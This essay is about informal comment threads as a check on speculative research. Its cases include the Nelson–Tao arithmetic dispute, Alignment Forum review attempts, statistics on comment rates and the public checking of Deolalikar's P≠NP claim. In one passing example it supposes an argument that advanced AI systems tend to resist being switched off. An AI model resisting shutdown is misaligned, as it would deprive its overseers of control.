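# Informal comment threads as quality control for speculative research

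## What comment-thread review is

In comment-thread review, readers check research by posting their objections publicly below it. Mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers who publish first on blogs and forums rely on it, and some of their work gets no other check. It can be quick. On 27 September 2011, John Baez (2011), in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, told readers of a group blog that Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician, was writing a book that claimed to prove ordinary arithmetic inconsistent. Within two hours, Baez had copied into the thread an objection that Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had posted on another site. Nelson disputed it, Tao expanded it twice, and on 1 October Nelson wrote, "You are quite right, and my original response was wrong," and withdrew the claim.

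Nelson and Tao disagreed about whether the same limit from a theorem of Gregory Chaitin could apply to many theories. The Kolmogorov complexity of a number x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Chaitin's theorem says that every consistent theory T of the relevant kind has a limit ℓ(T), such that T cannot prove K(x) > ℓ(T) for any particular x. The limit depends on T because the theorem's proof uses a program that checks proofs in T, and ℓ(T) has to exceed the length of that program. Nelson's outline applied the theorem to many restricted versions of one theory, each allowing only proofs up to a certain complexity, and kept the same ℓ for all of them. Tao objected that a checker for a restricted version must contain the restriction itself. Nelson's argument used more than 2^ℓ restrictions, so at least one would take more than ℓ bits to write down, and the limit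 failed for that one. Nelson answered that he used a single unrestricted checker throughout. Tao replied that this program might then find a proof of unbounded complexity, and that to get a contradiction from such a proof, Nelson would have to assume the consistency of the whole theory, which both men agreed he could not do.

Daniel Tausk found the same error independently and told Nelson in private, as Nelson (2011) acknowledged in *inconsistency of P*, a notice to a logicians' mailing list. The thread did not change Nelson's mind about arithmetic. According to the introduction to his *Elements* (2015), the book he left unfinished at his death, he went back to work the next day, and by March 2013 he was confident that he had corrected the error.

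A comment thread is a public, written, dated exchange attached to a post or paper, which readers join without being appointed. Speculative research is work whose main claim nobody has yet established, such as a claimed proof of a famous problem, a conceptual argument or a forecast. Calling work speculative is not a judgment of its author's competence. Formal peer review is assessment by readers whom an editor or committee appoints, and it ends in a decision on whether to publish. Red-teaming is criticism that somebody commissions or pays for, from people assigned to find what is wrong, and is named after the "red team" that plays the enemy in war games.

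### Five jobs

People who ask whether threads "work" as quality control often have different functions in mind. Ross-Hellauer (2017), in *What is open peer review?*, distinguishes two functions of formal peer review: judging whether a work is sound, and helping an editor select by novelty or importance. Some journals, including PLOS ONE, ask referees only about soundness, so the two can be separated in practice. A finer division has five functions: finding errors, filtering what deserves attention, improving the work, certifying it to outsiders, and recording the verdict.

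Finding an error means finding a real flaw in a claim, not just disliking or doubting it. One reader is enough if they are right and can show it. Nelson's outline would still have been wrong if a hundred commenters had praised it.

Filtering is different, because no single reader can tell which of a thousand posts are worth an afternoon's reading, and having many readers may help. In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) base their case for open review on a result Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently and are right more than half the time on average, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger jury. When each juror is right 51% of the time, a jury of 100 has about a 38% chance of reaching the wrong verdict and an 8% chance of a tie, while a jury of 100,000 reaches the wrong verdict about once in ten billion votes.

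Both assumptions are doubtful in a thread. Commenters read earlier comments, so their judgements are not independent, as Arvan and his co-authors acknowledge. And if jurors are wrong more often than right about some kind of work, a bigger jury does worse. Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, builds a counterexample of roughly this sort, in which established researchers favour work consistent with their own and the chance that a revolutionary idea gets published falls towards zero as the jury grows. This is a serious problem when a thread is used as a filter, but it matters much less for finding errors, because a lone dissenter with a correct calculation can outweigh the majority.

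A referee has some leverage to get a paper improved, because the author wants it accepted. A commenter has none and can only hope that the author cares enough to make changes. Dan Elton reports in *A Defense of Peer Review* (2024) that most of the changes referees asked of him concerned writing and presentation, and he thinks it naive to expect authors to make such changes once a paper is out.

Certifying a work to outsiders requires a short signal they can use without following the argument. A hiring committee cannot judge a technical dispute, but it can read the name of a journal. A comment thread may be useless to that committee even if it contains a far better assessment than any referee wrote.

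The last job, recording the verdict, is easy to overlook. The text of Baez's post still presents Nelson's claim as an open possibility and doesn't mention its withdrawal, which a reader has to find among 109 comments. Journals have the opposite weakness, since they publish the decision but traditionally not the reasons for it.

### How the three systems differ in structure

Much of this unevenness follows from who has power over whom.

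| | Comment thread | Formal peer review | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the critics? | The critics choose themselves | An editor or committee | Whoever commissions the exercise |
| Who must reply? | Nobody | The author, if the author wants acceptance | Whoever the terms of the commission name |
| Who sees the exchange? | Anyone | Usually the editor, the referees and the author | The commissioner, who may publish it |
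| Who decides? | Nobody; each reader judges | The editor or committee | The commissioner |
| When does it end? | When people stop writing | With acceptance, rejection or withdrawal | When the time or the money runs out |

The second row probably matters most. Nelson chose to answer Tao, and no editor would have held anything back if he had ignored the objection. A referee who agrees to review is obliged to deliver a report, but a reader has no such duty and can glance at a post and move on without leaving a trace. An empty thread may therefore mean either that readers found no flaw or that nobody looked for one.

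Real arrangements can combine comment threads with formal peer review. Ross-Hellauer collected 122 definitions of "open peer review" and found 22 combinations of seven traits, such as named referees, published reports and comment from the wider community. The journal *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, for instance, posts manuscripts for public discussion and also appoints referees. The discussion is a full comment thread, but an editor decides afterwards whether to publish the paper.

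### The venues

The oldest venues are research blogs, where a mathematician or a small group posts work and argues about it with anyone who comments. Baez's post appeared on one, the *n*-Category Café. The Polymath projects grew out of the blog of the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, who in early 2009 invited readers to prove a theorem together in the comments. Participants checked the proof while they were still writing it. MathOverflow, which a group of young mathematicians centred on Berkeley started later that year, is a question-and-answer site for research mathematics where users vote answers up and down.

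Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at Manchester, launched the Erdős problems site in 2023 to catalogue the questions Paul Erdős left behind and track progress on them. Each problem has a page where readers can post partial results, proofs and objections. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, counted 652 problems on the site that were still open in August 2026.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in 2009. The forum ranks posts and comments by karma, the total of readers' votes. The team that runs it also built the AI Alignment Forum, for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. According to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*, the site officially launched on 29 October 2018, after a trial version that July, and succeeded a smaller forum from around 2015.

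The Alignment Forum is the only venue here whose founders set out to replace a journal. They wrote at the launch that two decades earlier they might have put the effort into a conference or a journal, and that they expected a forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. The Forum selects some of its critics in advance, as an editor does. At the start, only its 50 to 100 members could post there directly, but everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anybody could reply, and members could promote an outsider's comment to the Forum.

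The AI Alignment Forum lists "distributed rating of quality (i.e. 'peer review')" among the benefits of its format. This describes filtering by votes and doesn't guarantee that anyone will go through an argument line by line. The Forum is also intended to serve as the field's archive. Some researchers evidently want more than that, since *An Alignment Journal* announces a new peer-reviewed journal in the same field. The announcement directs readers to LessWrong for comments.

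### Whether comments count as peer review

Scientists have argued for years over whether to call comment-thread review "post-publication peer review". Kent Anderson, a medical publisher, used the label himself when he launched online letters at the journal *Pediatrics* in 1998 as "P3R", short for post-publication peer review. The letters were better than he expected, and included a memorable statistical correction from a grocery store clerk. But in 2012, on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, he called the label marketing: "We had online letters. We didn't really have post-publication peer-review." He objected that nobody checks beforehand whether commenters are the author's peers, that they belong to no defined panel, and that nobody grades their work. He would have accepted the name for a system in which reviewers applied, an editor approved them, and the site kept their reviews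 apart from ordinary comments.

Stevan Harnad, a longtime journal editor, based the objection on accountability in *Post Peer Review Open Access, Commentary and Metrics* (2011). In journal review, a paper's author answers to the referees, the referees answer to the editor, and the editor and journal answer to readers. A self-appointed commenter answers to no one, and no journal's reputation suffers if the comment is wrong or the author ignores it. Harnad still wanted open commentary as a supplement to refereeing. Elton also criticizes the quality of the comments. When the psychologist Adam Mastroianni published a paper in his own newsletter, it drew more than 100 comments, but Elton estimates that only 5 to 10 percent contained scientifically useful criticism or feedback. That is still about five to ten useful comments, more than most journals would have collected, but someone has to find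 them among the rest.

On the other side, PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, adopted the disputed name for itself. After its users criticised a *Nature* paper on stem cells in detail, its organisers claimed that their kind of review had "easily outperformed even the most careful reviewing in the best journal". Arvan and his co-authors apply the term to mathematics and physics, where they see a "crowd-sourced" peer review of preprints alongside the journals' own. They point to a 2007 "theory of everything" by Garrett Lisi, a physicist with no academic post, which physicists discussed on blogs until they agreed that it was flawed. They concede that the evidence for a general practice of this kind is anecdotal. Simine Vazire, Neil Levy and a co-author go further in *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place*. They argue that thorough vetting takes more time and expertise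 than an editor and a few referees can supply, and that only review after publication can draw on enough experts, which would make journal refereeing a first filter before the main review.

A reader who commented on Anderson's post argued that post-publication peer review is a contradiction in terms if the purpose of review is to accept or reject papers, but that the formal apparatus may be unnecessary if the purpose is to spot weaknesses. This seems right, and it nearly resolves the dispute. Anderson and Harnad are mostly defending certification, which comment threads do badly, while PubPeer's organisers boast about finding errors. In the few experiments on the matter, appointed referees missed most of the errors planted for them, which doesn't help Anderson and Harnad's case.

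NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), a US standard for publishers, lists "post publication commenting" as one of four elements that describe a journal's review process, but it counts only comments on the publisher's own platform, which excludes sites such as PubPeer. Carvalho do Amaral's *Standard terminology for peer review* (2026) proposes a further category for comments made before publication. The NISO standard applies to journal articles, so it doesn't cover a thread under a blog post that never goes to a journal.

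### Claims that a short test can settle

How well a thread can review a claim depends heavily on the kind of claim. Here, a claim is checkable if a short argument, counterexample or calculation can settle whether an objection to it is right. Nelson's claim was checkable, and he and Tao reached the same view of his outline within four days even though they disagreed about the foundations of their subject.

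The test works just as well when the critic is mistaken. Quanta Magazine describes an exchange on the Erdős problems site in which a mathematician named van Doorn posted progress on a problem as a comment. Later that day another user, again Tao, claimed to have found a flaw. The two traded remarks quickly until van Doorn convinced Tao, who replied, "I see how your argument works now. Nice!" Both of them could look at the step in dispute, so Tao's reputation did not decide the matter.

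Suppose a commenter objects that an argument that advanced AI systems will tend to resist being switched off relies on too strong a premise. The author can give reasons for the premise and the commenter can find them weak, even if both are competent and honest, and no calculation will settle the disagreement. Ross-Hellauer cites a related contrast between reviewing in the humanities, which often weighs an argument's originality and cogency, and reviewing in the sciences, which leans more towards verifying results and methods. He notes that the ability to judge cogency carries over between fields more easily than knowledge of a specialist's tools. More people can therefore join a thread about a conceptual argument, although they will find it harder to resolve.

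Even a mathematical claim can be hard to settle in a comment thread. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Mathematicians debated possible flaws on blogs and in further preprints, and the dispute continued after a journal accepted the papers in 2020. Every step of a proof can be checked in principle, but an objection that takes months of study to assess is about as hard to resolve in a thread as an objection to a philosophical premise. Forecasts become easier to check with time. Until 2030, commenters can only argue over the reasoning behind a prediction about that year. After that, anyone can look up the answer, provided the author wrote down beforehand what would count as being wrong.

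## Getting qualified readers to look at a claim

A blog post's author has to hope that qualified people will find it and read it closely. In 2017 Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor known for work on decision theory, argued on the site that this arrangement is better than formal peer review before publication. Some academics had told Dai that peer review saves researchers time, because without it cranks and people repeating refuted ideas would swamp them. Dai replied that both are easy to spot on a forum.

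### Wei Dai's argument

Dai's argument has three premises. Every specialist in a field can see all the unfiltered work in it, whereas a journal shows a submission to two or three of them. Only one specialist has to notice that a piece is promising, because their comment will alert the rest. And since everything is public, people who comment carelessly damage their reputations. Dai concluded that open discussion is better at screening out bad work and directing attention to good work, but did not claim that it is better at finding errors.

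Specialists can read anything posted on a forum, but they may choose not to. One academic replied that filtering out cranks takes so much effort that academics have given up on it, and said they had stopped trying on LessWrong. Dai suggested that a busy academic could read only posts that already had many votes or praise from trusted people. That would save time, but it undermines much of the first premise, because the academic would no longer see unfiltered work and the first reading would fall to whoever has time to spare.

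Whether a forum can rely on one alert specialist to notice a good post depends on how many specialists are around. Suppose each has a 1% chance of opening a given post and seeing its promise. The chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 specialists, but only 18% with 20. Another participant, who ranked near the top of the site by karma, wrote that many smart people had drifted away from LessWrong and that it was discouraging to post something and get no response. This commenter thought that people contribute partly for status, and that there is little status to gain on a quiet forum. Dai agreed that status was a significant motive even for the work in decision theory.

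The most direct challenge came from an author whose published article had benefited greatly from two anonymous referees. They found important flaws, but the author thought they would probably have ignored the article if it had only appeared online. The journal obliged them to look for flaws, gave them a questionnaire to follow and expected a couple of pages from each. This is one person's experience, though, and in a later forum discussion someone who had written several physics papers said the only useful thing a referee had ever pointed out was a typo in an equation. Aczel and colleagues (2025) note in *The present and future of peer review* that reviewers with the right expertise often lack the time and incentives to be thorough. Still, even a referee who does a poor job has at least looked at the paper.

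Concern for reputation deters careful critics as well as careless ones. From 2013 to 2018, a US government service called PubMed Commons let researchers comment on articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, if they used their real names and had publications of their own. NCBI, the centre that runs PubMed, announced the closure in *PubMed Commons to be Discontinued* (2018) and blamed low participation, as users had commented on only 6,000 of 28 million articles. In a comment below the notice, Mike Tatham, a researcher at the University of Dundee, wrote that signed criticism took some bravery, because the people you criticise may later judge your papers and grant applications. He still supported the real-name rule because he thought it made people take more care.

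PubPeer, which allows anonymous comments, attracted roughly seven times as many comments as PubMed Commons. *RIP PubMed commons* (Jefferson and Doshi, 2018) put PubPeer's total at about 54,000, while Farabough's (2021) dissertation counted 7,629 comments from 1,551 people on PubMed Commons. Anonymity may not be the only reason, since PubPeer started a year earlier and one reader of the PubMed Commons closure notice had never heard of the site until it closed. Comparing the number of comments with the figure of 28 million is also harsh, because the index goes back decades and few people want to debate old papers.

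### How many flaws a given number of readers will find

If Dai's alert works, it sends many readers to the same post. This helps people decide what to read, but it can be a poor way to find errors. Finding errors depends more on coverage, the share of posted work that at least one qualified reader examines in detail, and after that on how the remaining readings are spread.

Suppose that a post contains a flaw and that each qualified reader who examines it has a probability p of finding the flaw. If n readers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

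1 − (1 − p)^n.

A hypothetical forum has 100 posts, each with one flaw, and enough expert time for 300 careful readings. Each reading has a probability p = 0.3 of finding the post's flaw. If every post gets three readings, each flaw has a 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% chance of being found, so readers find about 66 of the 100. If the same 300 readings are split so that ten popular posts get 21 each and the other 90 get one each, readers almost certainly find all ten flaws in the popular posts but only about 27 in the other 90, for a total of about 37.

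The difference comes from diminishing returns. The first reading of a post has a 30% chance of finding its flaw. The second has a 21% chance of being the first to find it, the third about 15%, and the twenty-first about 0.02%. In both versions of the example, every post gets at least one careful reading, so a real forum where many posts get none would do worse.

The formula assumes that readers miss things independently, but people with the same training often miss the same things. Suppose instead that no one on the forum can see half the flaws, and each reader finds any of the others with probability 0.6. The average reader still finds 30% of flaws, but several readers together find fewer than the formula predicts.

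| How the 300 readings fall | Flaws found if readers are independent | Flaws found if half are invisible to all readers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on each of 100 posts | 66 | 47 |
| 21 on each of 10 posts, 1 on each of the other 90 | 37 | 32 |

Spreading the readings evenly is still better, but by a smaller margin. The shared blind spot matters more when many people read a single post. Twenty-one independent readings would expose a flaw 99.9% of the time, but with the blind spot they expose it only half the time. After three insiders have read a post, a fourth has about a 2% chance of finding a flaw that they missed, while an outsider who has a 30% chance of seeing what insiders cannot would have at least a 15% chance.

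The example also counts every flaw equally, but a mistake in a post that many people rely on may do more harm. *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (Shimi, 2021) asked Alignment Forum readers which posts deserved close review. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, recommended the ones with the most karma, reasoning that people presumably like those posts, so flaws in them matter more. In the independent version of the example, the crowded pattern would be better only if a flaw in a popular post mattered more than nine times as much as one elsewhere. Even if it mattered ten times as much, the best plan would give each popular post nine readings, not 21, and the others two or three each. Kokotajlo's advice therefore makes sense for the first several readers of a popular post but not for the twentieth.

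### How often comments arrive

The best counts of how often papers get comments come from biology and medicine, where preprint servers and journals have long had comment sections. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* (Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) covers all 52,736 preprints posted on the two servers in 2020. By late March 2021, between 2 and 13 months after posting, 7.3% had at least one comment. The researchers read 1,921 comments from a sample of the commented preprints, with three evaluators assigned to each preprint. About a fifth of the sampled preprints had no comment from an outsider about their content.

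When outsiders did discuss the content, their comments were often useful. Of 1,125 such comments, 62% included a criticism, correction or suggestion, most often about interpretation or methods. But only 98 openly questioned a conclusion, and only 21 supplied new data or analyses. The comments averaged 99 words, compared with 477 for referees' reports in a cited study of open journal review.

The pattern was much the same before the pandemic. Malički and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019*, examined 1,983 preprints with exactly one public comment. The preprint's own authors wrote 31% of these comments. Of the rest, 42% contained praise, 17% contained criticism, and 12% were full review reports. Half of the outsiders' comments came within 23 days of posting, so a preprint that had gone months without one was probably past the period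 when it was most likely to get one.

Journals do no better at attracting comments. Wakeling, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *“No comment”?*, analysed 30,034 comments on articles that seven PLOS journals published from 2003 to 2016. Only 7.4% of articles had any comments, even counting those from the publisher's own accounts, though the rate reached 22% at *PLOS Medicine*. Only about half of the comments they classified discussed the research. Published criticism is rarer still at top-ranked journals generally. Hardwicke and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, sampled 2,066 articles from 2018 in journals that accepted letters, commentaries or online comments, and found a linked critique for 39 (1.9%). Some of those journals set strict limits on critiques, in one case 175 words.

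*Nature* tried harder than most to get comments. For four months in 2006, it invited authors whose submissions had passed the editors' first screening to post them for public comment while appointed referees worked as usual. ASAPbio, a group that promotes open reviewing, reproduces the figures from the journal's report. Authors agreed to post 71 of 1,369 papers. Thirty-three of these received no comments. The other 38 received 92 technical comments, 49 of them on just eight papers.

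Research Information's *Scientists are reluctant to join in with open peer review* reports that the pages averaged 5,600 views a week, or roughly one technical comment per thousand views. *Nature* (2006) reported that editors had several times contacted groups of scientists who might want to comment on particular papers. The journal's editors concluded that researchers were too busy and had too little career incentive to criticise their peers in public. Commenters had to sign their comments, as on PubMed Commons.

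These rates do not measure coverage. A specialist may read a preprint closely, find nothing wrong and leave no comment, or may email the author instead. A comment can also come from someone who read only the abstract. People visit LessWrong partly to argue, so its posts presumably attract comments more often than journal articles do. But the *Nature* trial suggests that an audience is not enough, and its lopsided pattern of comments closely resembles that of the invented forum. Wakeling and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 90% of people in an online community only watch, 9% contribute a little, and 1% produce much of the content. The Polymath projects also depended on a small core of contributors.

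### Trying to get detailed reviews on the Alignment Forum

Forums can attract plenty of comments and still lack close readings. In February 2021, Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to review Alignment Forum posts in depth, hoping to learn enough to write guidelines for an official review process. Shimi wrote that people there tended to comment on posts close to their own research or to share ideas a post had prompted, which was quite different from good peer review.

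Authors who replied were keen to have their work reviewed. Charlie Steiner offered a post that had received no feedback. Kokotajlo said that the post he considered his most important on AI timelines had received less feedback than he expected. Gordon Seidoh Worley had summarised one of his published papers, and couldn't tell whether people had failed to engage with its method because they disagreed, found it too obvious, or had some other reason.

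The three reviewers began with Kokotajlo's post on timelines, in *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten). Kokotajlo had argued that a trillion times more computing power would very probably be enough to build transformative AI with 2020's ideas, and that people who agreed should expect such AI sooner. The reviewers objected that this mattered only if that much computing power could plausibly arrive soon. Kokotajlo replied that he had never assumed it would. He argued that if twelve factors of ten are very likely enough, the chance is higher that six, which might be within reach, are enough too.

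One reviewer admitted having misread "by" a certain level of computing power as "at" that level, but still held that examples involving twelve factors of ten gave no reason to change one's mind about six. The discussion then turned to whether, when evidence rules out some possibilities, the others should all become more probable in proportion. A participant used a game with two coin tosses to show that they need not. The exchange cleared up a misreading and located the real disagreement, though it did not settle the forecast. Few posts get such attention, and this one did because three people had decided in advance to provide it. Perret wrote the second review, of a research agenda by Abram Demski, and again summarised the work, identified its hypotheses and assessed its relevance to the field.

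LessWrong also runs an annual review, in which users nominate, review and vote on older posts. Nominating is easier than reviewing. Halfway through the second annual review, *Review Voting Thread* reported that users had nominated 121 posts but written only 51 reviews, compared with 118 reviews the year before. Two years later, *Review AI Alignment posts* asked alignment researchers to use the annual review as a trial run for a proper review process of their own.

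Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher listed in that post among the people consulted, was unenthusiastic. He wrote that comments on the two forums "don't seem very good at engaging with details", and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of papers in the field. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing. Another commenter agreed that the forums had plenty of discussion about the importance of research but not much about its methods.

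Shah accepted that some people read closely. He had written several technical reviews in the previous six months, and he also gave authors feedback in private. He estimated that making that feedback public would take perhaps ten times more work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. Some of the best checking may therefore never appear in the thread.

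Shah had also said that reviewers would need to reason better than the authors. Someone replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah accepted the correction but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

### The case for not trusting threads at all

A doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford argued on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, that comments and votes there, on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum are no substitute for peer review at a respected venue. The student suggested several reasons. Commenters may not be experts, and they lack a referee's leverage over authors. If an author and a critic are still arguing six replies down, the post stands and hardly anyone reads the argument. The whole community may also share assumptions that outsiders have never accepted.

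The student admitted not knowing which of these differences matter, and argued mainly that because nearly every academic discipline has adopted peer review, a small movement should be slow to think it knows better. This is a fair argument for caution, especially for a funder or official who can't assess the work directly. But disciplines might keep peer review mainly for certification, so its popularity is weak evidence of which system finds more errors.

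The student's own example points to a different problem. A leading AI theory conference had accepted the student's paper, which proved that a certain kind of agent would not aim to kill everyone if its designers set one parameter high enough. The Alignment Forum post about it received 22 upvotes and one comment. If the result was as important as the student believed, the forum's readers missed it, which counts against Dai's premise that one alert specialist will bring in the rest. But peer review had not brought readers either. It had supplied a few referees and a formal acceptance, which are not enough to get a field to examine a paper.

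### What a poster can do

Asking people directly works better than waiting, though the yield is low. One researcher described on a PLOS blog how they sent 166 emails asking for comments on their *PLOS ONE* paper. The emails led to 22 exchanges and eight comments, about one comment for every 20 emails. One professor replied that most researchers let their published work speak for itself. Still, the paper received 14 comments in total, at a time when 90% of the journal's articles had none. The physicist with the typo thought a request to review a specific piece might draw more effort than an open invitation.

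Groups that already review together are worth approaching. In the study by Carneiro and colleagues, 75 comments came from organised efforts such as journal clubs and university classes. Their median length was 426 words, about ten times the overall median, and all but one included a criticism, correction or suggestion. However, readers may not need to be obliged to comment. Mastroianni, the psychologist with the newsletter, argues in *The dance of the naked emperors* that people comment much better out of interest than out of duty. He says the paper he posted himself brought him more useful criticism than his other publications, but he already had an audience, which most authors lack.

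It also helps to say what kind of criticism you want. In reply to Shimi, the alignment researcher John Wentworth listed five posts that he was confident about and invited readers to attack them ("Come at me bro"). He summarized each post's claim in a sentence and accepted in advance that "this seems true but not useful" would be a valid objection. Wentworth didn't want this to be the default, since much forum work is exploratory and needs some tolerance for loose ends. A reader who knows that an author considers a claim finished can spend an hour attacking it without worrying about being rude or premature.

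Based on the arithmetic, it seems better to invite at least one person from outside the usual circle before adding another regular. If the best criticism arrives by email, the author can ask permission to post it, so the critic doesn't have to rewrite it for the public.

An author learns very little when nobody comments on a post. Suppose a post has a 50% chance of being flawed and a 10% chance of being examined by a qualified reader, who would find and report an existing flaw 30% of the time. Silence then lowers the probability of a flaw only to about 49%. If three such readers are known to have examined the post independently and found nothing, the probability falls to about 26%. A busy thread can be just as uninformative as silence when its comments are praise, updates from the author, or arguments about whether the topic matters. Authors can find out whether qualified readers checked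 the post by asking those who found no problem to say so and to name the steps they checked.

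## Checking a claimed proof in public

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, claimed to have proved that P≠NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In December 2026 it was still not known whether the two classes are the same.

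According to *Crowdsourcing peer review* in Science News, a dozen or so leading researchers put aside other projects for a week to examine Deolalikar's claimed proof, and people left more than 1,000 comments on the blog of Richard Lipton, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech. They found serious errors within days, though Deolalikar did not concede them.

### How the proof was supposed to work

Deolalikar's proof concerned a problem called k-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining k variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A fast, polynomial-time algorithm exists for k = 2, but nobody has found one for k = 3 or above. Finding one would put every problem in NP into P, and showing that none exists would prove P≠NP.

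Deolalikar argued by contradiction. If P = NP, then k-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi had proved that any such algorithm can be rewritten in a logical language that builds up a relation in stages until it stops changing. Deolalikar argued that algorithms in this form can only produce sets of solutions with a fairly short description. But when k is at least 9 and the clauses are random and numerous enough, the solutions of k-SAT split into exponentially many clusters that lie far apart. He argued that no short description could cover all these clusters, which would complete the contradiction.

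### From 22 emails to a public thread

On Friday 6 August, Deolalikar emailed the paper to 22 researchers, without intending to have it checked in public. Lance Fortnow, one of the recipients, gives the date in *But This One Is Different* (2010), on the blog Computational Complexity. Stephen Cook, who first formulated the P versus NP question, described the paper in an email as a "relatively serious claim", and on 7 August a blogger named Greg Baker posted it.

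Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at Buffalo who helped Lipton with the blog, later wrote a day-by-day account, *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd*, as the first chapter of Lipton and Regan's *People, Problems, and Proofs* (2013). Regan says the leak went against Deolalikar's wishes. The logician Alasdair Urquhart disagreed on a mailing list, pointing out that Deolalikar had not asked any of the 22 to keep the paper secret (quoted in ravi, *Who released Deolalikar's proof into the wild?*, 2010).

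Lipton had only glanced at Deolalikar's paper when he published *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?* (2010) on the evening of Sunday 8 August. Regan read it for about forty minutes and suspected that the logical language, as Deolalikar used it, might not capture all of P. Lipton and Regan decided it was too early to put a judgement in the post itself, so Regan added his suspicion as a comment. Just after midnight Cris Moore, a specialist in random k-SAT, commented that a similar problem, k-XORSAT, also has clusters of solutions "but is of course in P".

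Lipton and Regan listed four main objections on Monday evening in *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (2010), with links to the comments that raised them. Three concerned the logic. The fourth, from Moore, was that hard instances of k-SAT might begin at a higher density of clauses than clusters do. The summary left out Moore's objection about k-XORSAT. Twenty minutes after the first comment, a reader called harrison wrote that the k-XORSAT objection looked like the most serious of Moore's points.

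### An argument that proves too much

In k-XORSAT, each clause says whether the sum of k variables is odd or even. Each variable is 0 or 1, and the symbol ⊕ means adding and keeping only the remainder after division by 2. Here is a small instance with k = 3:

x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 1

x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₄ = 0

x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄ = 1

Adding the first two equations cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves x₃ ⊕ x₄ = 1. The third equation then gives x₂ = 0, and x₁ and x₄ must both be the opposite of x₃. The only solutions are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which differ in three of their four values. This method is Gaussian elimination, which schoolchildren use to solve simultaneous equations, and it takes roughly n³ steps for n equations in n variables. It works just as well on large random instances, whose solutions form exponentially many clusters far apart, as Moore explained more fully on 10 August.

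If Deolalikar's argument relied only on the clusters, replacing k-SAT with k-XORSAT throughout would give a proof that k-XORSAT is not in P. But k-XORSAT is in P, because Gaussian elimination solves it in polynomial time, so at least one step of the argument would have to be wrong. Lipton explained the general test on 11 August in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof* (2010), and said he had used it to reject many of his own attempts. The test also casts doubt on an argument that would prove some other famous open statement too easily.

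A commenter on that post told a story about a young Berkeley professor who thought he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function, and called his former supervisor, Serge Lang. Lang asked which properties of the zeta function the proof used. Without reading the proof, he told the professor that it had to contain a mistake, because another function had all of those properties but did not satisfy the conclusion.

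This makes the test well suited to a comment thread. A critic can state the objection in a sentence without mastering all 102 pages, and the author can answer it by naming the step that works for k-SAT and fails for k-XORSAT. Aaronson, in *The ethics of scientific betting*, called the test the simplest sanity check for any attempted proof of P≠NP, and thought that someone who had a proof should be able to answer immediately.

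Lipton published Deolalikar's answer in the same post. Deolalikar wrote that the solutions of k-XORSAT have a short description because the equations are linear, and that 2-SAT never reaches the clustered phase. From 9-SAT onwards, he argued, there are clusters but no linearity, so no short description exists. This reply was plausible. Dimitris Achlioptas, whose theorems on random k-SAT Deolalikar had used, had pointed out the day before that the clusters of k-XORSAT are linearly related and that those of k-SAT probably are not.

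Within hours, however, a commenter identified a gap in the reply. We know that the solutions of k-XORSAT have a short description because we know a trick for solving it. If k-SAT had a trick that nobody had discovered, its solutions might have a short description too. Deolalikar had to prove that no such description exists, but he seemed to be assuming it. Assuming that k-SAT has no undiscovered trick comes close to assuming that P≠NP.

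Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist then at IBM, argued more generally that the shape of a problem's solution sets can't alone show that the problem is hard. If a k-SAT formula has a solution, we can swap each variable that the solution sets to 1 with its negation throughout the formula. Setting every variable to 0 satisfies the new formula, so an algorithm can solve it just by trying all zeros. The new set of solutions still has the same number of clusters as the old one and the same distances between them. A problem with an easy algorithm can therefore have solution sets as complicated as any in k-SAT. Williams explained in the comments on Lipton's *An Update On Vinay Deolalikar's "Proof"* (2010) that this holds even if finding the right swaps is hard.

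Williams had conceded on 10 August that the early version of this objection was not rigorous, because it did not identify where the proof failed. An anonymous commenter made the same complaint about the test in general and asked whether anyone had directly refuted a particular step. The complaint was fair, because the test can show that an argument contains an error but not where it is, and an author who believes in the proof may reasonably want to know.

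### Finding the broken steps

In the early hours of Tuesday 10 August, Terence Tao, Gil Kalai and Suresh Venkatasubramanian emailed Lipton and Regan to suggest organising the work on the Polymath project's wiki. Lipton (2010), in *Update on Deolalikar's Proof that P≠NP*, announced that the group wanted to help but did not yet know Deolalikar's wishes. Discussion continued in the blog's comments, while participants collected drafts, objections and technical notes on the wiki.

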